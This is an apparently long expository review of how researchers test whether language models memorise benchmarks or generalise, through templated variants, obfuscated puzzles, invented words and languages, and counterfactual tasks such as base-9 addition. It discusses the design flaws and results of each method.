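Gulati and colleagues simulated contamination by training a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. The variations therefore removed much but not all of the advantage of having seen the test, and answers that the variations left unchanged may explain some of the rest. This experiment is stronger evidence than the headline result for OpenAI's o1-preview, because the paper gives that model's relative loss as 46.8% in the abstract and 17% in the results section.

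*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) uses problems written purely in symbols, with no story. It expands 100 "seed" problems, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, into a set of 35,368. It allows a change only if the main solution technique still works. For example, the integral of *x*²e^(*x*) can become the integral of *x*²e^(*Fx*), because integration by parts solves both. Replacing *x*² with *x*^(2*B*) would break this rule, because the answer would then involve the gamma function, a more advanced tool.

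One seed asks for the limit of (2 tan(*x*/2)/*x*)^(3/*x*²) as *x* approaches 0. It shows the main types of change:

| Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | As above | e^(1/4) |
| Add letters | Multiply the whole by *A* and the exponent by *C* | *A*e^(*C*/4) |
| Replace the letters with numbers | *A* = 17, *C* = 57 | 17e^(57/4) |
| Insert expressions equal to 1 | Multiply the exponent by sin²(−*Fx*) + cos²(*Fx*) | e^(1/4) |

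The models averaged 74.6% accuracy on the seeds and 46.8% on the full set. Added difficulty probably explains part of the drop, because more than half of the full set consists of problems with inserted expressions, which take extra work to simplify. Shalyt and colleagues confirmed that the models could simplify each expression on its own, but many problems contain several at once.

Setting every added letter to 1 is a much simpler change and gives cleaner evidence, because it leaves the problem mathematically the same and made some expressions only 3–4% longer. In some cases, accuracy still fell by half or more. Stronger models lost less accuracy across the whole set. Without running code, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 95% accuracy on the seeds to 78.5% overall, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 43% to 11.8%.

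### Alice's sisters

A tester can also study one template closely. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked every model the same few questions, repeating each question at least 30 times. In their template, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If all the children share the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

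GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. Its average accuracy of 48% did not show this difference. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely depending on the values filled into the template, and most other models of the time averaged below 40%.

The control questions are the most useful part of the design. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints them in full. They keep the opening statement but ask something easier, such as how many siblings Alice has. Their numbers are chosen to give the same four correct answers as the main test (7, 3, 5 and 2). On these questions the swings mostly disappeared, so trouble with simple sums, family words or particular answers is unlikely to have caused the swings in the main test.

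The filling that GPT-4 failed also mentions the sisters first, while the one it solved mentions the brothers first. A tester would have to vary the order separately to know whether the numbers caused the failure.

Some early reasoning models were also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends version and two harder ones, and their scores varied only slightly. All of these models are now old, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

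### Typical fillings and the hardest fillings

Most templates can be filled in far more ways than anyone can test. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose fillings at random, which estimates a model's accuracy on a typical filling. Mondorf and colleagues search for fillings that are hard for a particular model, a method they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling.

They first need a measure of difficulty. They take 200 correct answers that the model gave to other fillings of the template and record its internal activity while it wrote each one, averaged into a single list of numbers. If the activity during a new answer is far from this cluster, the model has probably departed from the correct solution. They measure the distance as

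*D* = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*),

where *h* is the list for the new answer, *μ* is the average of the 200 lists and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the correct answers vary little.

When a filling of a GSM-Symbolic template that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong was paired with one it got right, the wrong one had the larger distance in 80% of pairs. The question's perplexity identified the wrong one in only 53% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

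The search starts from the original question or a random filling and repeats these steps:

1. Change one slot at a time in the current fillings, and add some random fillings.
2. Shortlist candidates, mostly by a cheap estimate of difficulty that uses only the question.
3. Run the model on the shortlist and compute the distance for each answer.
4. Keep the 16 fillings with the largest distances.

After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B got none of the kept fillings right on the median template. Across all the fillings the search explored, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower than on the original GSM8K questions, while on a random sample of the same size it was 9.7% lower. For the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%.

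Random sampling estimates how often a model fails, while a search looks for the fillings that make it fail. Suppose a model fails on 2% of a template's fillings. A random sample of 50 will contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. A good search will nearly always find failures, which is useful to someone who needs the model to work every time. However, the same model may score 0% if the results include only the hardest fillings.

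It is a poor measure of memorisation, though, because the tester has picked the variants, but not the originals, for being hard. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the drops reflect superficial cues and possibly contamination. But in the examples they examined, fillings of medium difficulty typically led to small arithmetic errors, and the weak result for perplexity suggests that the hard fillings weren't simply the ones with unusual text. A tester who wants to estimate the gap should sample fillings at random. A search beforehand is still useful, since it may find fillings that are hard only because the template is faulty.

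### How templates go wrong

Random values can produce absurd quantities. Srivastava and colleagues found that their programs occasionally drew numbers with ten or more digits, with which a model may miscalculate even if its reasoning is right. Limits on the numbers don't prevent every absurd problem; those in the egg template, for example, would allow 120 pianos in boxes of 12.

The fixed wording may also no longer fit the new values. One MATH problem describes a spinner with "four equal sections" and lists the number on each. The template keeps that phrase, but its program can add numbers to the list. GPT-4 solved the original problem, but on all three new versions it gave the reply reserved for questions it couldn't answer. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its original success was spurious. But if a version listed extra sections, the question contradicted itself, and declining to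 answer was reasonable. Smaller misfits are easy to overlook. For example, the GSM-Symbolic cooking template includes clams among the foods to be peeled.

Some new versions of a problem have the same answer as the original. Of the 541 MATH problems that GPT-4 solved in every version, 239 had no parts that could vary, so their "new" versions were copies of the original. Without these problems, GPT-4's relative loss rises from 58% to about 72%. A template can also produce the original answer by chance. For example, filling the egg template with 56 candles, boxes of 7 and 5 boxes sold gives 3, as in the original. The tester can reject such fillings or report their scores separately.

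A variant may be too close to the original to count as unusual. Shalyt and colleagues gave three models the original problem and its answer along with each variant. Accuracy rose by 2, 5.1 and 6.8 points on variants with three added letters or three-digit numbers, and by 2, 27 and 43.5 points on variants with only 1s in place of those letters. A model that remembers an original could therefore score much higher on the closest variants.

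Training on a template's fillings can improve a model's accuracy on that template without teaching it the broader skill. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems generated from the Alice template, including the test fillings. Its accuracy on most of these problems rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on a similar problem about Alice and her brother Bob.

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose common names and numbers close to the originals, which helps keep the variants from being harder. But a story about Sophia peeling onions is about as ordinary as any other word problem, so a small gap in accuracy between the originals and such variants doesn't rule out pattern recall.

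## Replacing the words and symbols: disguised languages, invented words and new grammars

A tester can replace a problem's words or symbols so that the text looks new but the solution stays the same. Researchers call this *obfuscation*, and it can make a problem look less familiar than a template can. Working out what information a solver relies on is hard, but necessary, because a replacement that removes it can make the question unanswerable.

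### Respelling a language

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in a language that few contestants know, together with their translations. Contestants work out the grammar from these and use it to translate something new. A language model may not need to work out the grammar if it already knows the language. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for instance, so a good score on a Welsh puzzle is poor evidence that it can work out a grammar. Khouja and colleagues therefore respelled each language by swapping its letters, and replaced its name with "Language X".

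One of the puzzles is about the Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with two respellings:

| Meaning | Turkish | Careful respelling | Careless respelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| tongue, tongueless | dil, dilsiz | lun, luntud | lon, lontod |
| salt, saltless | tuz, tuzsuz | vid, vidtid | ved, vedted |
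| end, endless | son, sonsuz | tes, testid | tus, tusted |
| house, houseless | ev, ? | oz, ? | iz, ? |
| Answer key | evsiz | oztud | iztod |

In the Turkish version, the solver sees -siz after *i* and -suz after *u* and *o*. None of the examples has an *e*, but *e* and *i* are both made with the tongue forward and the lips spread, while *o* and *u* are made with the tongue back and the lips rounded. So *e* should take -siz, as *i* does, and the answer is "evsiz".

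Both respellings change the consonants the same way (*d* becomes *l*, *l* becomes *n*, and so on). The careful one swaps the vowels in pairs, *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*. The solver sees -tud after *u* and -tid after *i* and *e*. Since *o* is like *u*, the answer is "oztud", which is "evsiz" in the new spelling.

The careless respelling changes each vowel separately: *e* becomes *i*, *i* becomes *o*, *o* becomes *u* and *u* becomes *e*. The solver sees -tod after *o* and -ted after *e* and *u*. Since *i* is like *e*, a model that reasons correctly will answer "izted", but it will get no credit because the answer key has "iztod".

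Turkish has four such pairs of vowels. Its eight vowels can be rearranged in 40,320 ways, but only 24 of those move the pairs as units. Every relationship the tester has to preserve reduces the number of possible disguises.

These relationships differ between puzzles, so the linguists on the team wrote separate rules for each one. In a Somali puzzle, *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* stay fixed because the solution depends on how these sounds change into one another. Loanwords also stay fixed if they help solvers get started. For example, many contestants had started a puzzle about the language Taa by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box". Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

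### What the respelling removed

The benchmark includes up to six respellings of each puzzle, which brings it to 6,995 short questions. An answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. On the respelled puzzles, GPT-5 scored highest, at 48%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with extended reasoning and 30% without it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

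Much of the drop seems to occur because respelling makes a model's prior knowledge of the languages less useful. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions but only 2% of the respelled ones. Without the examples, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Scores fell by 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle, and among the harder puzzles the drop was generally larger for languages with more speakers.

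Memory of specific puzzles is a less likely explanation. Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before the puzzles appeared online, and all four still did worse on the respelled versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15%. Five puzzles is a small sample, but no model could have memorized their answers. A model that already knows Finnish can use that knowledge on the original puzzle, so its score there doesn't measure how well it can work out an unknown grammar.

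The new spelling may also make the puzzles harder to read. To check this, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people who spoke only English. These people could not have relied on knowing the languages, but they still scored about 6 points lower on the respelled versions, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the same six puzzles, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, and the reasoning models' scores fell by about as much as the people's.

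Harder reading could therefore explain the reasoning models' entire drop on those six puzzles, but probably not their entire drop on Finnish or Japanese. Khouja and colleagues chose the six partly because Google Translate offered little help with them, so the models probably knew little of those languages either. The trial also can't detect difficulties that only models have, such as unfamiliar spellings being split into less useful tokens.

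GPT-5's score falls to 29% when only its worst result across six respellings of each question counts. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But random errors also lower a score calculated this way, as they did in the strict count that Srivastava and colleagues used for their mathematics templates.

### Changing the script

A simpler disguise keeps the spelling and changes the alphabet. In *Linguini*, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) collected 160 problems from the International Linguistic Olympiad, on which the best model of the time, Claude 3 Opus, scored 24%. They took 16 problems on which it had scored at least 75% and rewrote the unknown language in four other scripts. On 13 of the 16, the model did at least as well in one of the new scripts as in the Latin alphabet, so they concluded that it could still solve the problems.

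That is a lenient test, since the model had four chances to match its original score. Its average fell from 86% in the Latin alphabet to 65% in Greek, 63% in Georgian, 56% in Cyrillic and 39% in Armenian. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because Sánchez and colleagues had picked problems with high scores, some of which were probably lucky. Their letter-by-letter conversion may also have lost distinctions that the solution needed, and the vowel example shows how easily that happens.

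One of the 16 problems is about the Georgian language. The model scored 80% on it in the Latin alphabet, 13% in Cyrillic, 7% in Greek, 0% in Armenian and 100% in Georgian script. We would expect this if the model was relying on prior exposure to Georgian, which people normally write in that script. This is only one problem, but it suggests that testers could use some substitutions that make a text more familiar as a control.

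### Choosing the replacement names

Formal rules are easier to disguise than languages, because most of the names in them are arbitrary. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested models on 35 games written in a logical language that a computer can run. They gave the models the rules and a series of five moves, and asked for the resulting position. A program computed the right answer.

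They compared the original names with three kinds of replacement. The rule fragment in the table sets a square to blank, and the invented names are only illustrations. Each score is the percentage of positions that the model got exactly right.

| Names | Fragment of a rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `next (cell ?u ?v b)` | 73 | 59 | 39 | 13 |
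| Random strings | `next (x7kq2m ?u ?v r4tz9)` | 64 | 41 | 8 | 6 |
| Numbered placeholders | `next (term3 ?u ?v term8)` | 58 | 43 | 8 | 1 |
| Dictionary words | `next (chair ?u ?v forest)` | 52 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

Dictionary words lowered every model's score the most. Świechowski and colleagues had chosen them to be neutral, but suggest that their everyday meanings still interfered with the rules. Numbered placeholders have no such meanings, but they look alike and are easy to mix up. Random strings avoid both problems, although not every model scored higher with them than with placeholders.

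The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore be 21 points in a test that used only dictionary words and 9 points in one that used only random strings. Both versions removed the original names, so at least part of the larger gap comes from the replacement words. It's best to use several kinds of replacement and treat the smallest drop as the most cautious estimate of what the familiar names contributed.

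The size of the loss also depends on the scoring. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro if partly correct positions earn credit. By that measure, it did slightly better with random strings than with the original names. The loss is hard to call mild for GPT-OSS, whose exact score fell from 39% to 8%. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap also grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, probably because small errors add up.

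Familiar names can also cause mistakes. In a game called "farmers", the Gemini models applied two rules that common sense would suggest but the game's description didn't include. Disguising the names might even help a model on a game like that.

### Rewriting the logic

Some obfuscations change how a question expresses its logic. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions about formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions, including disguised versions that should have the same answers. GPT-5 scored 98% on the original formal logic questions but 56% on the disguised ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 82% and 61%. This halved the gap, but mostly because GPT-5 did worse on the originals.

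Many of the rewrites take more work to solve. For example, "Walk 5 km north and then 3 km east" becomes a route with six legs, some of which cancel out. The destination is the same, but the extra legs may explain some of GPT-5's drop from 64% to 44% on these questions. Two students averaged up to 99% on both versions of the LogiQAte questions. This shows people can answer them, but the scores are too close to 100% to tell whether the rewrites are harder.

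Some rewrites also change the meaning. Borah and colleagues turn "Humans are mammals" into a roundabout sentence that, put simply, denies that if there is anything that isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence asserts both that something isn't an animal and that all humans are mammals. The original asserts only the second. They also turn "A is the brother of B" into "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B", but a sister-in-law can be a spouse's sister, and her husband needn't be B's brother. A tester can catch logical errors by translating each rewritten sentence back into symbols and running a theorem prover on it. For family terms, the tester needs to check every relationship they could describe.

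In one version of the number series, Borah and colleagues replaced each number with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard program computes from any text. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the number, so the easiest way for a model to recognise the hash of 4 is to have seen it in training. This disguise therefore rewards the kind of memory that obfuscation is meant to remove.

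### Invented words in English sentences

A tester can also replace just one word in a sentence with an invented one. Linguists call such words nonce words and have long used them to find out what people know about grammar apart from the words they have heard. Someone who hears "He sipped the glempkit" will guess that a glempkit is a drink. If they already know that it's a container, they will take the sentence to mean that he sipped what was inside.

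This second kind of reinterpretation is called coercion, because the sentence forces a new meaning onto the word. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tests it with invented words. Four sentences establish that a glempkit is a container, or that a "tropmir" is a substance. The model then chooses whether sipping the glempkit or chipping the tropmir is the more natural ending. Two English speakers chose the ending in which the container's name stands for its contents 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 75% of the time and Qwen3-32B 85%, but three of the smaller or cheaper models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With real words such as "bottle" and "wine", every model was well above chance, and GPT-5.4 reached 90%.

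People also learn what not to say. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat", but rarely "the asleep cat". According to one theory, which linguists call preemption, they notice that others keep choosing a different phrase where "the asleep cat" would have made sense, and conclude that it isn't normal English. Bonial and colleagues tested whether models extend the restriction to new adjectives that resemble "asleep". The table gives the percentage of choices in which the adjective came before the noun. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg (2011).

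| | "asleep" type | "sleeping" type | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 98 | 80 | 85 |

With real words, the models avoided "the asleep cat" much as people do. With invented words, people still put adjectives like "asneld" before the noun 26 points less often than adjectives like "blelming", while GPT-5.4 put them there 10 points more often. When Bonial and colleagues asked directly which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep", the models were right nearly every time, but they didn't apply the restriction against putting those adjectives before the noun.

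Another experiment tested a restriction on verbs. We can say "sold her sister the document" but not usually "transported her sister the document". When context showed that an invented verb meant something like selling or like transporting, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini kept part of this distinction. This restriction may be easier to extend to new verbs because it depends on what the verb means, which the context supplies.

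A test can also use a rare construction. A construction is a sentence pattern with a meaning of its own, like "The higher you fly, the harder you fall". Bonial and colleagues report that Scivetti and colleagues (2025) found that models drew good inferences from common constructions but did much worse on less common ones with identical syntax. Because the syntax is the same, trouble parsing the sentences is unlikely to be the cause. The rarer constructions may still have less obvious meanings, and a tester would need people's scores on both kinds to check this.

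### When the language has no strict rule

The results for invented adjectives make it unclear which answer a test should count as correct. People put words like "asneld" before the noun 62% of the time, so a test that marked every "the asneld cat" as an error would mark most of their answers wrong.

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object that many tests of language models rest on the assumption that a natural language follows strict, separable rules, and count any departure from these as a failure to understand language. In their view, speakers rely on flexible constructions that overlap and depend on context. A model that departs from a supposed rule may therefore be responding correctly to how people use the language.

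Bonial and colleagues describe an experiment by Theakston (2004) in which both children and adults found ungrammatical sentences more acceptable when the verb was rare. A model that distinguishes good sentences from bad ones less sharply when the words are rare, as in the grammar tests of White and Arase, may therefore be doing what people do. Testers would then be wrong to assume that a perfect rule-follower would score the same at every frequency, because there is no rule that applies equally to rare and common words.

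The objection applies most strongly to tests of grammar and meaning in natural language, including those that use nonce words and rare constructions. It also applies to COGS, which requires one strict mapping from English sentences to logical formulas. It applies little to the disguised games, where a program determines the next position. LingOly-TOO falls in between. Its puzzles come from real languages, but the puzzle writers chose examples that lead to definite answers, and the respelling doesn't change the grammar.

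A designer can answer the objection by using human behaviour as the standard instead of the rule, and testing whether the model's choices shift between familiar and invented words in the same way as people's. The preemption study partly does this, so its result doesn't depend only on whether models broke a rule. But Boyd and Goldberg recorded what people said, while most of the models chose between two written options, and the items weren't all the same. Giving people and models the same items and the same task would make the comparison much stronger. If the test needs a single right answer, the designer can keep only the items on which nearly all speakers agree.

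### Languages that exist only in the prompt

The other answer is to invent the language and state its rules. Usage can't then override them, because nobody has ever used the language.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). The title refers to a well-known criticism that language models only stitch together text without regard to meaning. The researchers gave models descriptions of invented languages, without sample outputs, and chose descriptions that required very unlikely text. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. All of these are well behind current models.

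One set of tasks tests whether a model is following an instruction or copying the prompt. Two prompts contained the same list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. One told the model to write an ordinary English story, and the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57% after the second, so seeing the pairs was not enough to make GPT-4o use them. The base Llama model's output did not differ reliably between the two prompts.

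In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the prompt also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related.

Success on the translation tasks is the hardest to explain as copying. The source language marks past, present and future with -qw, -jx and -kz, while the target language marks the same tenses with -jx, -kz and -qw. A model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. The full task combines about 15 such requirements. A harder version has about 17 and requires an answer made of numbers and punctuation, with no characters from the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is best, Qwen3-32B with reasoning typically scored 0.65 on the harder version, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama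 scored zero. Qwen3-32B with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

Those exact matches are the study's strongest evidence. Zimmerman and colleagues also count outputs that are closer to the key than random strings are, but a model can pass that test with the right characters in the wrong order.

They also checked whether the models might have seen the tasks before. They searched eight public training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in a few unrelated passages. A simple program that predicts the next token by looking up matching text in those collections gave a correct continuation for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts. The search can't cover the unpublished training data of GPT-4o or Qwen3, and Zimmerman and colleagues mention that ChatGPT seemed to recall part of a rule weeks after their early trials.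 Still, to succeed by recalling items, a model would need to have seen the answers as well as the rules, which seems very unlikely here.

The study therefore gives good evidence that some models can follow a new rule even when it conflicts with familiar text. It doesn't measure how often they rely on familiarity instead. A frequency effect could explain the drop on the version with numbers and punctuation, but so could that version's additional requirements.

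Writing invented languages by hand is slow, and a program can generate formal ones in bulk. RELIC, by Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), generates a grammar, shows it to the model and asks whether a given string belongs to the language. A tiny grammar of this kind has four rules:

- S → A B
- B → S A
- B → k
- A → t

Each arrow means that the symbol on the left can become what is on the right. Starting from S, we get A B, and then "t k". If we expand B into S A instead, we get A S A, and then "t t k t". Every string in this language has exactly one more *t* before the *k* than after it, so "t t k t" belongs and "t k t t" doesn't. Both have the same letters, so a model can't tell them apart by checking which symbols occur and has to combine the rules.

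The program can always generate another grammar, so answers to earlier ones don't help, and the tester can make the task as hard as necessary. Petty, Hu and colleagues found that as the grammars and strings became more complex, accuracy fell towards chance and models relied more on shallow shortcuts. These are effects of difficulty, however. Every grammar is new, so there is no familiar version against which to measure a gap in accuracy.

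A designer could compare matching brackets, as in "( )", with a variant that replaces the brackets with two rare symbols. Matching brackets follow a simple grammar that is extremely common in computer code. The variant would have the same rules and string lengths, so a difference in accuracy would be easier to attribute to familiarity.

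## Changing one rule of a familiar task

A *counterfactual task*, such as the apples problem in base 9, keeps the solution method but changes a condition people normally take for granted.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced the term "counterfactual" for tests of this kind. They write a task as a function *f_w*(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w*, the "world", is the set of conditions it assumes. For addition, *x* is a pair of numbers and *w* includes the number base. An ordinary test set varies only *x*, whereas a counterfactual test changes *w* and states the change in the prompt. As with other variants, the comparison is fair only if the new questions are no harder than the originals.

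### Adding in base 9

Here is 27 + 48 in both bases:

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 7 + 8 is fifteen | 7 + 8 is fifteen |
| Split the result | One ten and 5 left over | One nine and 6 left over |
| Write and carry | Write 5, carry 1 | Write 6, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| Answer | 75 | 76 |

It's worth recording wrong answers too, because they can show what went wrong:

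- 75 suggests that the model ignored the base.
- 66 suggests that it forgot the carry.
- 83 suggests that it added in base 10 and then converted the result, since seventy-five is 83 in base 9.
- 69 suggests that it converted both numbers to base 10 (25 and 44), added them and forgot to convert back.

Only the first of these is a simple case of giving the familiar answer.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. Outside base 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Every base-9 sum therefore has a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none. But GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right when it answered directly, so carrying itself was not the problem.

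### Checking that the model has understood the change

A model may fail a counterfactual task because it misread or ignored the new condition. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, a much easier question that also depends on the condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30, because 8 is the highest digit. A model still using base 10 will answer 29.

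Half of the check questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, and half used numbers ending in 0. The number after 20 is 21 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that always used base 10 would still score 50%. GPT-4 scored 90%. Suppose it used the right base on a share *u* of the questions and base 10 on the rest. Then *u* + (1 − *u*)/2 = 0.9, so *u* is 0.8. On that assumption, misunderstanding the base could explain about 20 points of GPT-4's gap in base 9, which was 60 points even when it reasoned step by step.

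PaLM-2 scored 53.5% on the same check and Claude scored 47.5%, about what we would expect if they ignored the base. Both scored close to zero on base-9 addition, but this doesn't show whether they could have added in base 9 if they had understood the instruction.

A check can also be too hard. One task uses a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. In its check, the model must give the result of expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "u" in ordinary Python and "t" in the changed version. The model has to work out what the code returns, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstood the change.

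### Results on eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The tasks covered arithmetic, programming, logic, chess, grammar, directions, drawing, guitar and ukulele chords, melodies and the card game SET. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of the tasks when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual (%) | Changed (%) | Check (%) |
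|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Positions count from one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 also did worse on the other tasks. It completed a set of three cards in SET every time under the usual rules, but only 61% of the time when one rule was reversed. The gap was smallest in grammar, where GPT-4 found the subject and verb in 76% of ordinary English sentences and 66–70% of sentences with rearranged word order. Scores on the changed tasks were mostly better than chance, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

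The chess result doesn't look like recitation, though. Every opening in the test was legal from one starting position and illegal from the other. If GPT-4 had ignored the swap and answered with its usual 88% accuracy, it would have scored about 12%. It scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably taking the new position into account but making mistakes about where the pieces were.

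The logic result depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They selected 81 problems in which GPT-4 rated all the premises as true and its rating of the conclusion on its own matched the right answer. GPT-4 could therefore have solved the original problems by common sense, without any logic. Rewriting the premises removed this help, so the 16-point gap partly measures how useful common sense had been. In a separate analysis of 1,204 problems, all four models were also right more often when their rating of the conclusion happened to match the answer.

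### Which changes matter most

If familiarity causes the gap, the gap should be smaller when the changed condition is also fairly common. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10, so closeness doesn't explain the pattern.

For guitar chords, accuracy did seem to depend on how close the tuning was to the standard one. When GPT-4 answered directly, it gave correct finger positions for 48% of chords in standard tuning. This fell to 18% when one string moved up from A to B, 8% when it moved to C, and 2% when a second string changed as well. Its best score on a changed tuning was 23%, for a popular one called drop-D. That could be another effect of how common a condition is, but drop-D beat the next-best tuning by only five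 chords out of 120.

A designer can also misjudge which condition is more usual. In the task about directions, Wu and colleagues treated north as the negative direction on the vertical axis, as most image-processing software does. When they swapped north and south, PaLM-2's accuracy rose from 84% to 95%. The "changed" version puts north at the top of an ordinary graph, which may be the more familiar arrangement. Counting how often each condition occurs in public text, as with the cipher shifts, is safer than relying on intuition.

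Questions that were harder in the usual version tended to be harder in the changed one, and models that did better on one version usually did better on the other. Wu and colleagues therefore think that ordinary benchmarks are still useful, and that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

They also saw a sign of memorisation in how accuracy changed with the length of the numbers. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. They argue that extra digits should matter less when a model has memorised the answers. But a model that got each column right 62% of the time would score 38% on two columns and 15% on four, almost exactly GPT-4's base-9 scores. The steeper fall in base 9 could therefore come from more mistakes per column.

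### Adding worked examples

Wu and colleagues then put up to 16 solved sums in the prompt, each with its steps written out. GPT-4's accuracy (%) changed as follows:

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

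The gap closed in base 8 but remained at 11 to 13 points in the other three bases. Wu and colleagues say the improvement levels off and more examples are unlikely to close the gap. That fits the results for base 9 better than those for base 11, where accuracy still rose 7 points between 8 and 16 examples. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases also use letters as digits.

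GPT-4's score on base-8 addition depended heavily on the prompt. It got 82% when it answered directly, 60% when asked to think step by step, and 97% after one example. A test that used only the step-by-step prompt would have suggested that GPT-4 was bad at adding in base 8, although one example was enough for it to do so almost perfectly.

### Limits of the design

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a changed task may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. In the melody task, a model names a particular note of a tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that needing this step may itself show dependence on the usual key. That may be true, but a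 model that transposes correctly has still used a general rule, and testers need other ways to match difficulty.

A model may also translate a question back into its familiar form. If the designer turns premises about dogs into premises about headphones, a model can put "dogs" back and solve the original. This would make the gap too small. Wu and colleagues banned rotation commands for a similar reason when they asked for upside-down drawings. Changes such as a new number base are better because simply replacing words or symbols doesn't undo them.

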